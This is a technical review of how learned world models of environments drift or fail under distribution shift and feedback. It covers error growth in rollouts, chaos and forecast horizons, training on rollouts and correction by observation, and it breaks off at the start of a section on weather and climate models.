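# Stability and brittleness of learned environmental models under changing conditions and feedback

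## What a learned model of an environment is and how its conditions change

A learned environmental model is a function, fitted to data, that predicts how the state of some part of the world will change, often in response to an action. Machine-learning researchers usually call such models world models. Meteorologists run them in place of physical simulations of the atmosphere, and roboticists use them to compare movements before making one. Control theorists were already using predictive models to guide decisions in the 1960s and 1970s, mostly with equations that engineers had written by hand. A learned model replaces those equations with a neural network or some other flexible function. It can then cover processes that nobody has managed to write down, but it gives less assurance that its predictions are reliable. A physics simulator may come with explicit assumptions about where it is valid,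 as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, whereas a learned model depends on its data and on how far it generalises beyond them.

A learned model's reliability depends on how closely the conditions of use resemble the conditions in its training data. These conditions can change because the environment changes, or because the model's own output comes back to it as its next input, as training data or as altered surroundings.

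### Encoder, predictor and use

Most current designs have two parts, which Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) describe in *stable-worldmodel*, a software platform for testing world models. An encoder E takes an observation o, such as a camera image, and compresses it into a latent state s, a short list of numbers. A predictor P takes that latent state and an action a and returns the next latent state s′:

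s = E(o)

s′ = P(s, a)

A weather model has no actions, so the second equation becomes s′ = P(s). A single observation often contains too little information (one photograph of a rolling ball does not show its direction), so many encoders take the whole history of observations and actions as input. The result is still only a summary, which Wang and colleagues call a "learned statistic of history". They distinguish it from the physical state because two histories can be equivalent for predicting a reward but differ in the one fact that determines whether an action is safe.

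Applying P repeatedly, with each output serving as the next input, produces a rollout. It matters a good deal how long a rollout runs before new observations correct it. In the operational definition in *WorldFoundry* (2026), the model infers its state afresh from each new observation before it predicts further. A robot may get that correction many times a second, while a ten-day weather forecast gets none until someone starts a new forecast.

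People use rollouts in different ways. A forecaster reads the prediction directly from the rollout. A planner compares rollouts for many candidate action sequences, adds up a penalty along each and picks the sequence with the lowest total. In model predictive control, the machine executes only the first few actions of that sequence, then observes again and replans. A simulator uses rollouts as artificial experience to test or train a policy (a rule that assigns actions to states). Wang and colleagues point out that a policy trained this way can retain the model's biases even if it never queries the model again once in service.

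### How conditions depart from the data

A distribution shift is any difference between the conditions a model was trained in and the conditions it is used in. It is a covariate shift if new kinds of input appear but the rule linking inputs to outcomes stays the same, and a concept shift if the rule itself changes. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) illustrates both with a traffic-signal controller whose input is the number of vehicles in each lane. Heavier traffic produces counts that were absent from training, which is a covariate shift. The same counts may also be followed by very different traffic over the next minute than they used to be, which is a concept shift. How a change is classified depends partly on what the sensors record. Lane counts leave out cars still on their way to the junction, and if the input included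 them, some apparent changes in the rule would turn out to be new inputs under the old rule.

A change in the inputs and a change in the rule are harder to measure separately than to define. The usual measure of a changed rule is the average gap between the old and new rules over the inputs that occur in use. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that this number is arbitrary once some of those inputs lie outside the training range, because the training data do not determine the old rule there. They instead pair new inputs with nearby training inputs and compare outcomes within the pairs. The pairing uses optimal transport, a method that turns one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. Their measure is well defined and can be estimated from samples, but it does not isolate a change of rule. If the rule is always y =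 2x, every training input is 0 and every new input is 1, it gives a concept shift of 2 even though the rule has not changed. When a model receives inputs outside its training data, it is hard to tell whether the rule has changed or was never observed there.

Covariate shift alone can greatly reduce a model's performance. Maes and colleagues tested three world models on Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent must push a T-shaped block into place. Two of them, LeWM and PLDM, each succeeded in 50.8% of trials under normal conditions, but only 6% when the background canvas changed colour. The third, DINO-WM, whose encoder comes from a large pretrained vision model, fell from 20% to 10%. The mechanics of pushing hadn't changed, so the failure must have come from the encoder. A model is brittle when a small change in conditions makes it lose most of its usefulness. This evidence suggests that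 brittleness should be described relative to a particular change, since PLDM lost most of its performance when the canvas colour changed but none when the agent's shape changed (52%).

A model's own actions can also lead it into conditions it was not trained on, even when the environment itself does not change. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) analysed this problem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, for programs that learn to copy an expert. For example, a program trained on an expert driver's record has data from the middle of the road. One small mistake puts the car near the verge, where the expert never was, and more mistakes follow. In the worst case, the number of mistakes grows with the square of the length of the drive. Ross and colleagues proposed letting the program drive, recording the states it reached and asking the expert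 for the right action in each.

### Four ways for output to return

That example is a feedback loop. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann et al., 2023) distinguishes open-loop systems from closed-loop ones, in which the output returns as input to some component. A learned environmental model can be part of four kinds of closed loop, which differ in what the output passes through before it returns.

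In a rollout, the model uses each prediction directly as its next input. *UniMM* (2025), a framework for simulating many interacting agents, describes how this compounds errors. An imperfect prediction creates an input unlike the training data, the model makes a larger error on that input, and the next input is even less like the training data. Developers can train against this. *MoRE* (2026), a world model for robots, fed predictions back as inputs during training and scored the entire rollout against the recorded scenes, so that training covered the kind of input the model meets in use.

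When a planner uses the model's output, the planner's search determines which predictions matter. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that a new policy leads the model to states and actions that are rare in its data. Search also adds a selection effect, because a planner comparing thousands of candidate plans is more likely to choose one that the model overrates than one that it underrates.

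A model's output may also affect later training data, either directly or indirectly. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (2024) treats repeated retraining as a dynamical system. In an example of indirect feedback from Pagan and colleagues, a lender learns about repayment only from the people whose loans the model led it to approve. Feedback is direct when generative models train on generated data, and the loss of accuracy or diversity over successive generations is called model collapse.

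In the remaining loop, the model's output changes the world. For example, a model predicts that a borrower will probably default, the lender charges more interest to cover the risk, and the higher interest makes default more likely. Researchers call this performative prediction, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reviews its mechanisms. Accurate historical data doesn't prevent the problem, because the previous model influenced the outcomes it records.

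Feedback is not harmful in itself. Engineers call feedback positive if it amplifies a disturbance and negative if it damps one. Pagan and colleagues warn that positive feedback is guaranteed to cause instability only in linear systems; in other systems, an effect such as saturation can stop the growth. They also simulated a recommender system with 1,000 users. In one version, feedback gradually removed a measurement bias against one group. In another, users who received no recommendation left the platform, and one of two groups of roughly equal size shrank from 504 members to 89 and stayed at that level. Both versions converged to a steady state, so both count as stable in systems theory.

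### Maps, attractors and exponents

Dynamical systems theory has terms for telling such outcomes apart, and one-variable examples are enough to explain them. A map is a rule that turns the current state into the next one, x′ = f(x). A predictor without actions is a map, and its rollout is called an orbit. A fixed point is a state that the map leaves unchanged. The map x′ = 0.5x + 1 has a fixed point at 2, and an orbit starting at 10 goes 10, 6, 4, 3, 2.5, ... towards it. A map is a contraction if there is a constant k below 1 such that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ k|x − y| for every pair of states. The example is a contraction with k = 0.5, so the distance between any two orbits halves at every step. Stefan Banach proved in 1922 that if the state space has no gaps, a contraction has exactly one fixed point and every orbit converges to it.

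The logistic map, x′ = rx(1 − x), with x between 0 and 1 and r a constant no larger than 4, can behave in more ways. Santos, Junior and colleagues (2025) recall in *Invariant density statistical quantifiers and a temperature for the logistic map* that for r above 1 it has a fixed point at (r − 1)/r, which attracts orbits up to r = 3. At r = 2.5 that point is 0.6. Le and Gandhi (2024) explain in *Exploring Geometrical Properties of Chaotic Systems* that a fixed point is attracting if the slope of the map there is smaller than 1 in size. Here the slope, r(1 − 2x), is −0.5. If the state is moved from 0.6 to 0.61, the next two values are about 0.5948 and 0.6026, so the deviation changes sign and roughly halves each time. With many variables, a matrix called the Jacobian replaces the slope. It gives the effect of a small change in each current variable on each next one.

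The Lyapunov exponent averages the stretching along an orbit; in one variable it is the mean of ln|f′(x)| over the states visited. Nearby orbits converge if the exponent is negative and separate if it is positive. *Lyapunov exponent and natural invariant density determination of chaotic maps* (2009) uses the value at r = 2.5, −ln 2, as a test case. At r = 4 the exponent is +ln 2 for almost every starting point, according to *On a generalization of the logistic map*. Gaps then double on average with each step, and a discrepancy of one part in a million grows to the size of the whole interval in about twenty steps. The orbit is chaotic, and long-range prediction of its values fails even though they always stay between 0 and 1.

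An attractor is a set of states that orbits settle towards, and its basin is the set of starting points that lead there. At r = 2.5 the attractor is the single point 0.6, and its basin is everything strictly between 0 and 1. Some systems have several attractors. The map x′ = 1.5x − 0.5x³ has one at −1 and one at 1. The border between their basins is at 0, so orbits that start at −0.01 and 0.01 end up two units apart. Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, stress that each basin has its own long-run statistics, so data from one basin may not describe another.

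Those long-run statistics can be described precisely by an invariant measure, a distribution over states that the map leaves unchanged. Where a long orbit settles to one, the measure gives the share of time the orbit spends in each region. For the logistic map at r = 4, its density is 1/(π√(x(1 − x))), so an orbit from nearly any starting point spends about 20% of its time below 0.1, another 20% above 0.9 and only 6% between 0.45 and 0.55. Roughly, weather corresponds to a particular orbit, which becomes unpredictable after a while, and climate corresponds to the distribution, which remains predictable.

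### What "stable" can mean

Papers on learned models use the word "stable" for several properties. It can mean that the values in a rollout stay bounded. It can also mean that a rollout is insensitive to small disturbances, either in the sense of Lyapunov stability, which requires nearby orbits to stay nearby, or of asymptotic stability, which also requires them to converge. Under the map x′ = 1 − x, an example from Le and Gandhi, a disturbance neither grows nor fades, so the map is Lyapunov stable but not asymptotically stable. "Stable" can also mean that a rollout has the same long-run statistics as the real system, or that the model remains useful for decisions when conditions change, which a brittle model does not.

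The logistic map is enough to distinguish these. Suppose the real system has r = 4 and training has produced a model with a slightly wrong constant, either 3.83 or 4.01. Someone uses the model to predict, from the true current value, whether the next value will exceed 0.5.

| | Model with r = 3.83 | Model with r = 4.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest one-step error | 0.0425 | 0.0025 |
| Typical rollout | settles into the cycle 0.156, 0.505, 0.957 | leaves the interval after some 30 steps, then falls without limit |
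| Small disturbances | fade in the long run | grow |
| Long-run statistics | wrong | none |
| Wrong decisions | about 1.4% | about 0.1% |

Either model is good enough for the one-step decision. The model with r = 4.01 is seventeen times more accurate per step, but its rollouts become useless after a short while. From 0.5 it predicts 1.0025, just outside the interval. The next value is about −0.01, and each later value is several times further below zero. The model with r = 3.83 stays bounded and recovers from disturbances, but its rollouts repeat three values forever, while the real system moves over the whole interval.

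Trained networks can also have low test error but get a system's long-term behaviour wrong. Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024), in *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, fitted networks to the Lorenz system, a chaotic three-variable model of atmospheric convection. One network had an average relative error below 5% on 8,000 test points, yet its long orbits were unlike almost any orbit of the real system. The distance between the true and learned distributions, measured by how far probability has to move to turn one into the other, was 18.97. It fell to 0.68 when training also matched the Jacobian, the matrix of the system's derivatives. Two other architectures improved from 1.36 to 0.14 and from 10.5 to 1.3, so the size of the failure depends heavily on the architecture. Training without the Jacobian recovered the rate at which nearby orbits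 separate, but not the rate at which they contract back towards the attractor. Jacobian matching needs the true derivatives. Park and colleagues had the equations, but someone with only measurements usually does not.

A model's accuracy can also fail to reflect how useful it is for decisions. In the Push-T experiments, Maes and colleagues ran 256 trajectories in each of four settings, from familiar to heavily altered, and compared the prediction errors for successful and failed plans. Errors rose as the settings became less familiar, but within each setting the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped, and the size of the error was a poor guide to whether a plan had worked.

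## How errors grow, fade or get corrected when a model runs on its own predictions

At every step of a rollout, the model adds a new error and also shrinks or enlarges the errors it has already made. A long rollout can stay usable with mediocre predictions if the old errors shrink, but if they grow, it eventually goes wrong no matter how accurate each prediction is.

### The error recursion

Let f be the map of the real system and F the learned map. After n steps the real system is in state xₙ and the model is in state yₙ, so the gap between them is Eₙ = |xₙ − yₙ|. The next gap is |f(xₙ) − F(yₙ)|. Adding and subtracting F(xₙ) inside it gives

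Eₙ₊₁ ≤ |f(xₙ) − F(xₙ)| + |F(xₙ) − F(yₙ)| ≤ d + L·Eₙ

Here d is the largest one-step error, and L, the model's Lipschitz constant, is the largest factor by which F can stretch the distance between two states. A model with L below 1 is a contraction. If the rollout starts from the true state, the gap is at most d after one step and d + Ld after two. After T steps

E_T ≤ d(1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)) = d(L^T − 1)/(L − 1)

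or simply Td if L = 1. With a one-step error of 0.01 the ceiling on the gap is as follows.

| L | After 5 steps | After 50 steps | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.10 | never above 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | rises by 0.01 a step |
| 1.1 | 0.06 | 11.6 | rises by about 10% a step |

These models would look almost the same in a five-step test. *Small Models, Strong Priors* (2026), a paper on compact neural networks that solve differential equations, uses the same recursion to explain why a lower one-step error only delays the failure when L exceeds 1. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a version for models that predict probabilities, measuring the gap between two distributions by how far probability has to move to turn one into the other.

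The formula gives an upper bound that can be far too high, because L is the largest stretching factor anywhere. The logistic map at r = 4 stretches small gaps by a factor of up to 4 near the ends of its interval but only by 2 on average. Over ten steps, the bound allows millionfold growth, although thousandfold growth is typical. The value of d also needs care, because test sets usually supply an average error, which can hide large errors in rare states. The "true" states in many of these tests also come from a numerical solver that has its own errors. Köhler (2026), in *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back*, shows that a network can sometimes be more accurate than the solver it learned from.

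L should not always be small. An architecture with built-in damping keeps its errors bounded, but without outside inputs, every rollout of a contraction converges to the same fixed point, which is wrong if the real system is chaotic. *Small Models, Strong Priors* puts the minimum L for reproducing the chaos at e^(λΔt), where λ is the system's largest Lyapunov exponent and Δt is the time step.

### Errors that grow before they fade

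When a state has many variables, L alone leaves out much of how errors behave. For small errors, the next error is roughly the Jacobian multiplied by the current one. Many analyses look only at the Jacobian's spectral radius, the size of its largest eigenvalue. According to *A Constitutive Markov Physics-Informed Neural Operator (MPNO) for Autoregressive Stability* (2026), errors under a fixed matrix eventually vanish if the spectral radius is below 1, and almost all of them grow without limit if it is above 1. That is correct, but errors can take many steps to vanish.

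Suppose a model has errors a and b in two variables, and each step turns a into 0.9a + b and b into 0.9b. Both eigenvalues are 0.9, which alone would suggest that errors only shrink, but an initial error of 1 in b produces an error of 3.9 in a after nine steps. The error in a doesn't fall below 1 again until step 35. If the model also adds 0.01 to b at every step, b settles at 0.1, as the recursion with L = 0.9 predicts, but a settles at 1.0. The system's Lipschitz constant is about 1.53, and the simple recursion with that value would wrongly predict unlimited growth.

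Such transient growth occurs in non-normal matrices. A normal matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, the directions that it only stretches or shrinks, so an error along one never spreads to another. Pervez and Locatello (2026), in *Controlling Transient Amplification Improves Long-horizon Rollouts*, argue that transient growth accounts for much of the drift in neural simulators, because people run them for tens to hundreds of steps, where it matters most.

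A nonlinear model has a different Jacobian at each state, so errors can also grow when each Jacobian, applied repeatedly, would make them fade. For example, if one step turns an error (a, b) into (0.5a + 2b, 0.5b) and the next turns any error (a, b) into (0.5a, 2a + 0.5b), both matrices have a spectral radius of 0.5, and repeating either one would eventually remove any error. Alternating them multiplies the error by about 4.5 every two steps, indefinitely. This can't happen if the matrices are normal and commute (their order makes no difference), because they then share a set of perpendicular eigenvectors.

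Pervez and Locatello therefore added two penalties to the usual training loss, one for Jacobians that are far from being normal matrices and one for successive Jacobians that do not commute. They estimated both with random test vectors, which avoids computing the full matrices, and the penalties add no computation when the model is in use. One test used the Korteweg–de Vries equation, which describes waves in shallow water and is not chaotic, so any drift must come from the model. They trained the models on single waves over 200 steps, then ran them for up to 25 times as long, including on as many as three interacting waves. The standard network was slightly more accurate over the first few steps, but the penalised one was more accurate later.

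The experiments support the method better than the theorem behind it does. The theorem assumes that every Jacobian shrinks every error, which already rules out transient growth. It proves only that errors fade faster when the Jacobians are nearly normal and nearly commute.

### Networks in which nodes and links both carry errors

Coupling between two kinds of error also matters when the state is a network. Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, studied models of environments such as a set of software agents and the tools they call, where each agent or tool is a node and each dependency a link. If the links stay fixed, their bound is the recursion above with

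L = (activation factor) × (network factor) × (weight factor)

The activation factor is the Lipschitz constant of the nonlinear function between layers. The network factor is the spectral radius of the adjacency matrix, which records which nodes are linked. The weight factor is the product, across layers, of the most each layer's weights can stretch an input. For 50 nodes, the network factor ranges from 2 for a chain to 49 when every node is linked to every other.

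If the model also predicts the links, node errors and link errors feed each other:

next node error ≤ L_X · (node error) + L_A · (link error) + new node error

next link error ≤ M_X · (node error) + M_A · (link error) + new link error

The long-run growth factor is the spectral radius of the 2×2 matrix of these coefficients,

½[(L_X + M_A) + √((L_X − M_A)² + 4·L_A·M_X)]

Suppose node errors and link errors would each shrink to 0.9 of their size on their own, but each also adds 0.2 of its size to the other. The combined factor is 1.1, so the errors grow, and the model moves from the first row of the table above to the last. Song and Cai also use the growth factor to bound how much worse the chosen plan can be than the best one.

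Song and Cai's experiments show how loose the fixed-link bound is. The estimated factor was 8.7 per step for the chain and 224.9 for the fully connected network, which would allow errors to grow enormously over 32 steps. Yet the median error of both networks hardly changed between steps 4 and 32, and the fully connected network ended with the lowest error of the seven types. One likely reason is that the adjacency factor is not normalised, whereas a typical graph network divides incoming signals by the number of links. Errors did tend to grow faster in networks with a higher estimated factor, so the factor may help to rank networks, but it does not predict the size of the error.

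The evidence for training on changing links is stronger. In all 36 paired comparisons, models trained on networks with changing links did better on such networks than models trained with fixed links, and their node error after 32 steps was 11 times lower on average. Song and Cai also report that the coupled factor exceeded both separate factors in all 108 trained models. This follows from the formula whenever both coupling terms are positive, so it shows little more than that the models had learned some coupling. Their training method, which penalises large weights and rollout drift, kept a basic graph network from failing, but an ordinary message-passing network without those penalties was still slightly more accurate from four steps onwards.

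### The forecast horizon under chaos

In a chaotic system a small initial error ε grows on average like ε·e^(λt). It reaches a tolerance Δ after

T = ln(Δ/ε)/λ

The forecast horizon is the time a small initial error takes to grow to a chosen limit. For the logistic map at r = 4, where the Lyapunov exponent λ is ln 2, an initial error of one in a million reaches 0.1 after about 17 steps. Each thousandfold improvement in the starting measurement adds about ten steps, because the gain is always ln(1000)/λ. For the Lorenz system, whose largest exponent is about 0.9 per unit of time, the same improvement adds about 7.7 units.

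Reducing model error also extends the forecast horizon only logarithmically. If the initial state is exact but each step adds an error d, the earliest errors grow for the longest time and soon dominate the total, which is then proportional to d·e^(λT). Reducing d a thousandfold again adds ln(1000)/λ to the horizon.

Parts of the same state can have very different prediction horizons. *Certified World Models* (Wang, 2026) separates the directions in which errors expand, stay level or contract. Repeated small defects grow exponentially in expanding directions, add up linearly in neutral ones and level off in contracting ones. These are the rows of the table above, applied to each direction separately. A quantity that the model conserves exactly, such as energy in a system without friction, has no limit on its horizon. If the model breaks the conservation law by a small amount η per step, the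 error in that quantity after T steps is at most Tη.

Wang mainly studies a guarantee about prediction error that comes from symmetry. Suppose that rotating a table by 90 degrees, along with everything on it and every push applied to it, rotates the outcome by 90 degrees. A model is equivariant if its predictions rotate in the same way. Its error on the rotated scene then exactly equals its error on the original at every prediction horizon. Combinations of symmetries need no separate check, so in one test six basic symmetries covered all 64 combinations. Wang also proves a converse, that a predictor must be equivariant if its error stays constant in this way for every possible symmetric environment.

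The guarantee is only that the error stays the same, and that error may be large. It also requires the real dynamics to have the symmetry, so a model that treats all directions alike will be wrong about a tilted table.

Building a system's symmetry into a network, which makes the network equivariant, can also improve estimates of the forecast horizon. Lorenz-96 is a chaotic test system of variables arranged in a ring, each obeying the same rule. With 40 variables, an equivariant network closely recovered all the Lyapunov exponents (R² of 0.98 to 0.99). An unconstrained network with the same amount of data gave estimates worse than a constant guess. Its largest exponent was about 3.4 times too high, which would make the estimated forecast horizon less than a third of its true length.

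### Why the statistics may survive, and when they do not

After the horizon, a rollout no longer matches the real orbit from the same start, but it may still match a different real orbit. Suppose a model of the map x′ = 2x, where only the fractional part is kept, makes an error of at most d per step. Going forward from the same start, the gap between the rollout and the real orbit doubles at each step. But we can build a different real orbit backwards from the rollout's last point, always choosing whichever of the two possible predecessors is nearer to the rollout. Each step back halves the gap and adds at most d/2, so the gap is at most d/2 one step from the end, ¾d two steps from the end, and never more than d.

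Mathematicians say that a real orbit shadows a model's rollout when it starts from a slightly different point and stays close to the rollout. In systems where every direction expands or contracts at a definite rate, except the direction of motion in continuous time, real orbits shadow all the rollouts of a sufficiently close model. The model's long-run statistics will then be right, provided that the shadowing orbits are typical of the system.

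A simulation with no one-step error can still produce completely wrong long-run statistics. Suppose a computer repeatedly doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. If it stores the number with 53 binary digits, it can do this without any error. Each step moves the digits one place to the left and drops the first, so after 53 steps none are left and the orbit stays at 0. This is the true orbit of the stored number, but the orbit of almost every other number spreads evenly over the interval.

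Park and colleagues prove that a model reproduces the long-run statistics if it matches both the values and the Jacobian of the real map along its own rollouts, and if the shadowing orbits are typical with high probability. A small one-step error guarantees neither condition. For example, adding 0.001·sin(1000x) to a perfect model changes its predictions by at most 0.001 but changes its slope by up to 1, which is enough to turn a contracting region into an expanding one.

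This explains why Jacobian matching helped so much on the Lorenz system. It also helped on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a chaotic equation used to model flame fronts, represented here with 127 variables. The best model trained with Jacobians got more than half of the first 64 Lyapunov exponents right to within 10%, while the best model trained on one-step error alone got two. Most of the systems tested do not meet the strict mathematical condition for shadowing, so the method also worked in cases the proof does not cover.

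Training with Jacobians failed on the "plucked" tent map, a one-variable system known for atypical shadowing orbits. The trained network matched the map and its slopes well, but the network's Lyapunov exponent and statistics were wrong. More data does not necessarily fix this, because the real system's statistics are sensitive to small changes in its rule. Estimating Jacobians also takes a lot of computation in systems with many variables.

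### Training on long-run statistics

Another option is to include the statistics in the training objective. Park and colleagues tried a generative model that reproduced the Lorenz distribution well but had the wrong dynamics. It contained random noise, although the Lorenz system has none, and errors contracted at a rate of 11.8 instead of 14.5. It also needed about a million samples, compared with 10,000 for Jacobian matching.

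Huang, Botvinick-Greenhouse and Yang (2026), in *Data-Adaptive Learning of Dynamical Systems by Matching Transfer Operators and Invariant Measures*, compared two statistical objectives for training. They divided the state space into cells, with more cells where the data were dense, and estimated, for each pair of cells, the probability of moving from one to the other in one step. The leading eigenvector of the matrix of these probabilities approximates the invariant measure. One objective is to match this eigenvector, and the other is to match the entire matrix. With sharp cell boundaries, the training algorithm would get no signal when a prediction moved slightly within a cell, so they let each prediction belong partly to several nearby cells.

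Matching the entire matrix worked well on sparse, noisy data. With 500 noisy pairs of states from the Lorenz system, the distance between the learned and real long-run distributions was 5.4, compared with 19.7 for a network trained on one-step error. The next-step error was also slightly lower, at 0.51 against 0.60. Several of the networks trained on one-step error settled into cycles or fixed points that the real system does not have. Huang and colleagues stopped each training run when its own loss had fallen to a set fraction of the starting value, so the size of the advantage may depend partly on that choice.

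Matching only the invariant measure is riskier because very different rules can have the same invariant measure. For example, doubling a number and keeping the fractional part spreads orbits evenly between 0 and 1, and so does tripling it, but the two rules give different next values for nearly every number. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem on the Lorenz system by supplying two of its three equations. They had no equations for their test on sea surface temperatures. They trained on 449 months of data, reduced to four spatial patterns, and forecast the months that followed. The one-step error was 117.7 when they matched the invariant measure alone and 26.0 when they matched the matrix. They still recommend the invariant measure when data are too sparse or noisy to estimate the transitions.

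### Training a model on its own rollouts

These objectives change what counts as a good model, while another approach keeps the ordinary prediction error and changes the inputs. Standard training, known as teacher forcing, always starts from a true state and minimises the average of |F(xₖ) − xₖ₊₁|². *Bias-Constrained Diffusion Schedules for PDE Emulations* (2026) contrasts this with unrolled training, in which the model starts from a true state and runs on its own output for M steps, and the loss adds up the squared gaps at all M steps. The robot model *MoRE* was trained this way so that its training inputs would include its own errors.

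Unrolled training can lower L in the recursion by allowing a larger d. Suppose it lowers L from 1.1 to 1.05 and doubles d from 0.01 to 0.02. The ceiling after 50 steps falls from 11.6 to 4.2, but the ceiling after five steps rises from 0.06 to 0.11. The new model has the lower ceiling only from about step 25. *Small Models, Strong Priors* reports an example of this trade-off, in which fine-tuning on rollouts made single predictions worse but improved rollouts up to the length used in training.

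Unrolling takes a lot of memory and computing time because the training algorithm has to trace the effect of each weight back through every step. *Predicting Change, Not States* (2024) notes that both grow in proportion to the number of steps. Chaos is a more basic obstacle, because the traced effect contains a product of Jacobians that grows like e^(λT). In a long rollout, this makes the training signal from early steps enormous and useless.

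The "pushforward trick" from *Message Passing Neural PDE Solvers* (2022) trains a model to recover from realistic errors in its input. The model makes one prediction, then uses it as input for a second. The loss applies only to the second prediction, and the training algorithm treats the first as fixed. If the algorithm could also adjust the first prediction, it would make the error smaller instead of training the model to recover from it. The same paper also has the model predict several time steps at once, so that its output is fed back as input less often.

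Adding random noise to the inputs is simpler still, but real rollout errors have a structure that random noise lacks. *BubbleML* (2023), a collection of data on boiling liquids, includes experiments that used both random noise and the pushforward step. The pushforward step became more likely as training went on, with a 50% chance halfway through. The paper reports that using it from the start fails, presumably because an untrained model's predictions are too poor to learn from. The flood model in *Toward an Operational GNN-Based Multimesh Surrogate for Fast Flood Forecasting* (2026) was trained on a similar schedule, with the share of true inputs falling steadily from 100% to zero.

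The benefit of training on rollouts varies. *Predicting Change, Not States* found the pushforward trick unnecessary for simple equations, and its gains were modest on harder ones when the model already predicted rates of change. Training on rollouts can only keep the model from adding to the error growth inherent in a chaotic system, not remove that growth.

### Correction by observation

A model in regular contact with the real system does not have to rely on its own stability. Suppose that after each step someone measures the state, and that the next prediction includes a correction equal to a gain g times the difference between the measurement and the model's state. In a one-variable system that multiplies every gap by L, the recursion becomes

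Eₙ₊₁ = (L − g)·Eₙ + d

With L = 1.1, d = 0.01 and g = 0.3, the factor L − g is 0.8 and the gap settles at 0.01/0.2 = 0.05. Without the correction, the gap would exceed 11 by step 50. This scheme, which control engineers call an observer, works here for any gain g between 0.1 and 2.1. A smaller gain is too weak to offset the growth, and a larger one makes each correction overshoot by more than the last.

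The more accurate the sensor is compared with the model, the higher the gain should be. A gain of 1.1 would cancel the old gap and leave only 0.01, but it would also amplify the sensor's noise by 10%, while a gain of 0.3 halves it.

An, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy*, applied an observer to robots. Their world model predicts the next latent state, and its weights stay fixed after training. Each prediction already starts from the latest observation, so the feedback, unlike that described above, serves to remove errors that the model repeats. The system keeps a running estimate of the state, which it advances using the model's corrected predictions. The difference e between the observed state and this estimate reflects past errors, and the system adds g·e to the next prediction.

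Suppose the model underestimates every movement by 0.1 and the gain is 0.5. The difference e starts at 0, then rises to 0.1, 0.15 and 0.175, approaching 0.2. The correction is half of e, so it approaches 0.1, and the prediction error shrinks from 0.1 to 0.05 to 0.025 and towards zero. An and colleagues prove that the prediction error goes to zero whenever the model's error is bounded and settles to a constant, and the gain per step is between 0 and 2.

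Corrections can make predictions worse if the error does not settle. If the model alternately overestimated and underestimated by 0.1, each correction would arrive one step late and push in the wrong direction. With a gain of 0.5, the prediction error would rise from 0.1 to 0.133.

When An and colleagues started robots in arm positions outside the training data, feedback cut the squared prediction error by 73.3% in a simulated task of fitting a square nut, by 65.4% when a real robot put a peach in a box and by 76.4% when it opened a drawer. Even the largest of these cuts in squared error means that the typical error only roughly halved. On a simulated benchmark with a wider range of changes, the cuts were 47.8% for altered lighting, 42.2% for altered backgrounds, 19.4% for arm positions, 12.3% for object layouts and 6.8% for sensor noise. Feedback may have helped more with lighting than with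 noise because a change of lighting probably produces much the same error at every step, whereas noise does not.

The robots also succeeded more often when the corrected model's predictions guided their diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random one. Average success across seven simulated tasks was 52%, compared with 40% for the policy alone and 43% with guidance from the uncorrected model. With unfamiliar starting positions, success rose from 40% to 80% with the peach and from 20% to 70% with the drawer, in 20 trials each.

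The complete method's gains also came partly from giving more weight to the parts of the latent state that respond to the robot's actions. In the square-nut task, feedback without this weighting removed almost three quarters of the squared error, but the success rate was 40%, the same as with guidance from the uncorrected model. In the two other tasks with this comparison, feedback alone raised the success rate by 8 and 10 percentage points. The complete method also reduced the squared error of Fast-WAM-Joint, a large pretrained model, by 18.3% with unfamiliar arm positions and raised its success rate from 77.1% to 81.4%. This kind of guidance makes each decision slower.

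When observations are limited, the forecast horizon can determine when to take them. Wang tested two networks' estimates of the horizon, using the same forecaster of the 40-variable Lorenz-96 system and the same fixed number of observations. A median of 10% of forecasts exceeded the error tolerance when the equivariant network's estimate set the schedule, compared with 63% for the unconstrained network's estimate. The unconstrained network's schedule took observations about three times too often and used them up early. Extra calibration data could correct its estimate, so the equivariant network's advantage is that it doesn't need the extra data.

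### What correction cannot fix

Observations help correct errors only in variables that affect the sensor readings. The error in any other hidden variable follows the original recursion, whatever the gain. In a hypothetical case from Wang and colleagues, a robot approaches an obstacle that has gone out of view, and the robot's internal state loses the obstacle's position. The model predicts a clear path, and the planner takes it. The observations agree with the predictions until the obstacle comes back into view, when a delay in execution may leave the robot too little time to stop.

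Slow sensors weaken the correction even when they measure the right thing. In the example with L = 1.1 and a gain of 0.3, one observation every three steps is just enough to shrink the gap, which changes by a factor of 1.1 × 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.97 per cycle. With one every four steps, the factor is 1.06 and the gap grows. If measurements arrive at every step but five steps late, the correction responds to a gap that has since changed, and the error swings back and forth by growing amounts. A higher gain can make up for infrequent measurements, but it worsens the swings caused by late ones.

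Errors are hardest to correct when it is unclear why the prediction and the observation disagree. Suppose a robot's camera shows the gripper two centimetres lower than the model predicted. The load may be heavier than any in the training data, a motor may have slipped, or someone may have knocked the camera. A correction for a heavier load should carry over to later predictions, while a correction for a single motor slip should fade quickly. If the camera has moved, following the observation makes the estimate worse. Wang and colleagues treat errors in observation, internal state, dynamics and execution as distinct for this reason, and they list attribution among the unresolved problems. Identifying the cause takes independent evidence, such as a second sensor or a test movement, because a single measured difference could come from any of them.

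## Weather and climate models run for years on their own output

A ten-day forecast takes about 40 six-hour steps. Climate research needs runs of years or decades, with no observations of the atmosphere to correct them. Developers often use the same kinds of network for both. They train these networks on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical simulation, and usually score the predictions over a few days at most. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that this training does not target the many-year statistics researchers use to judge a climate model.

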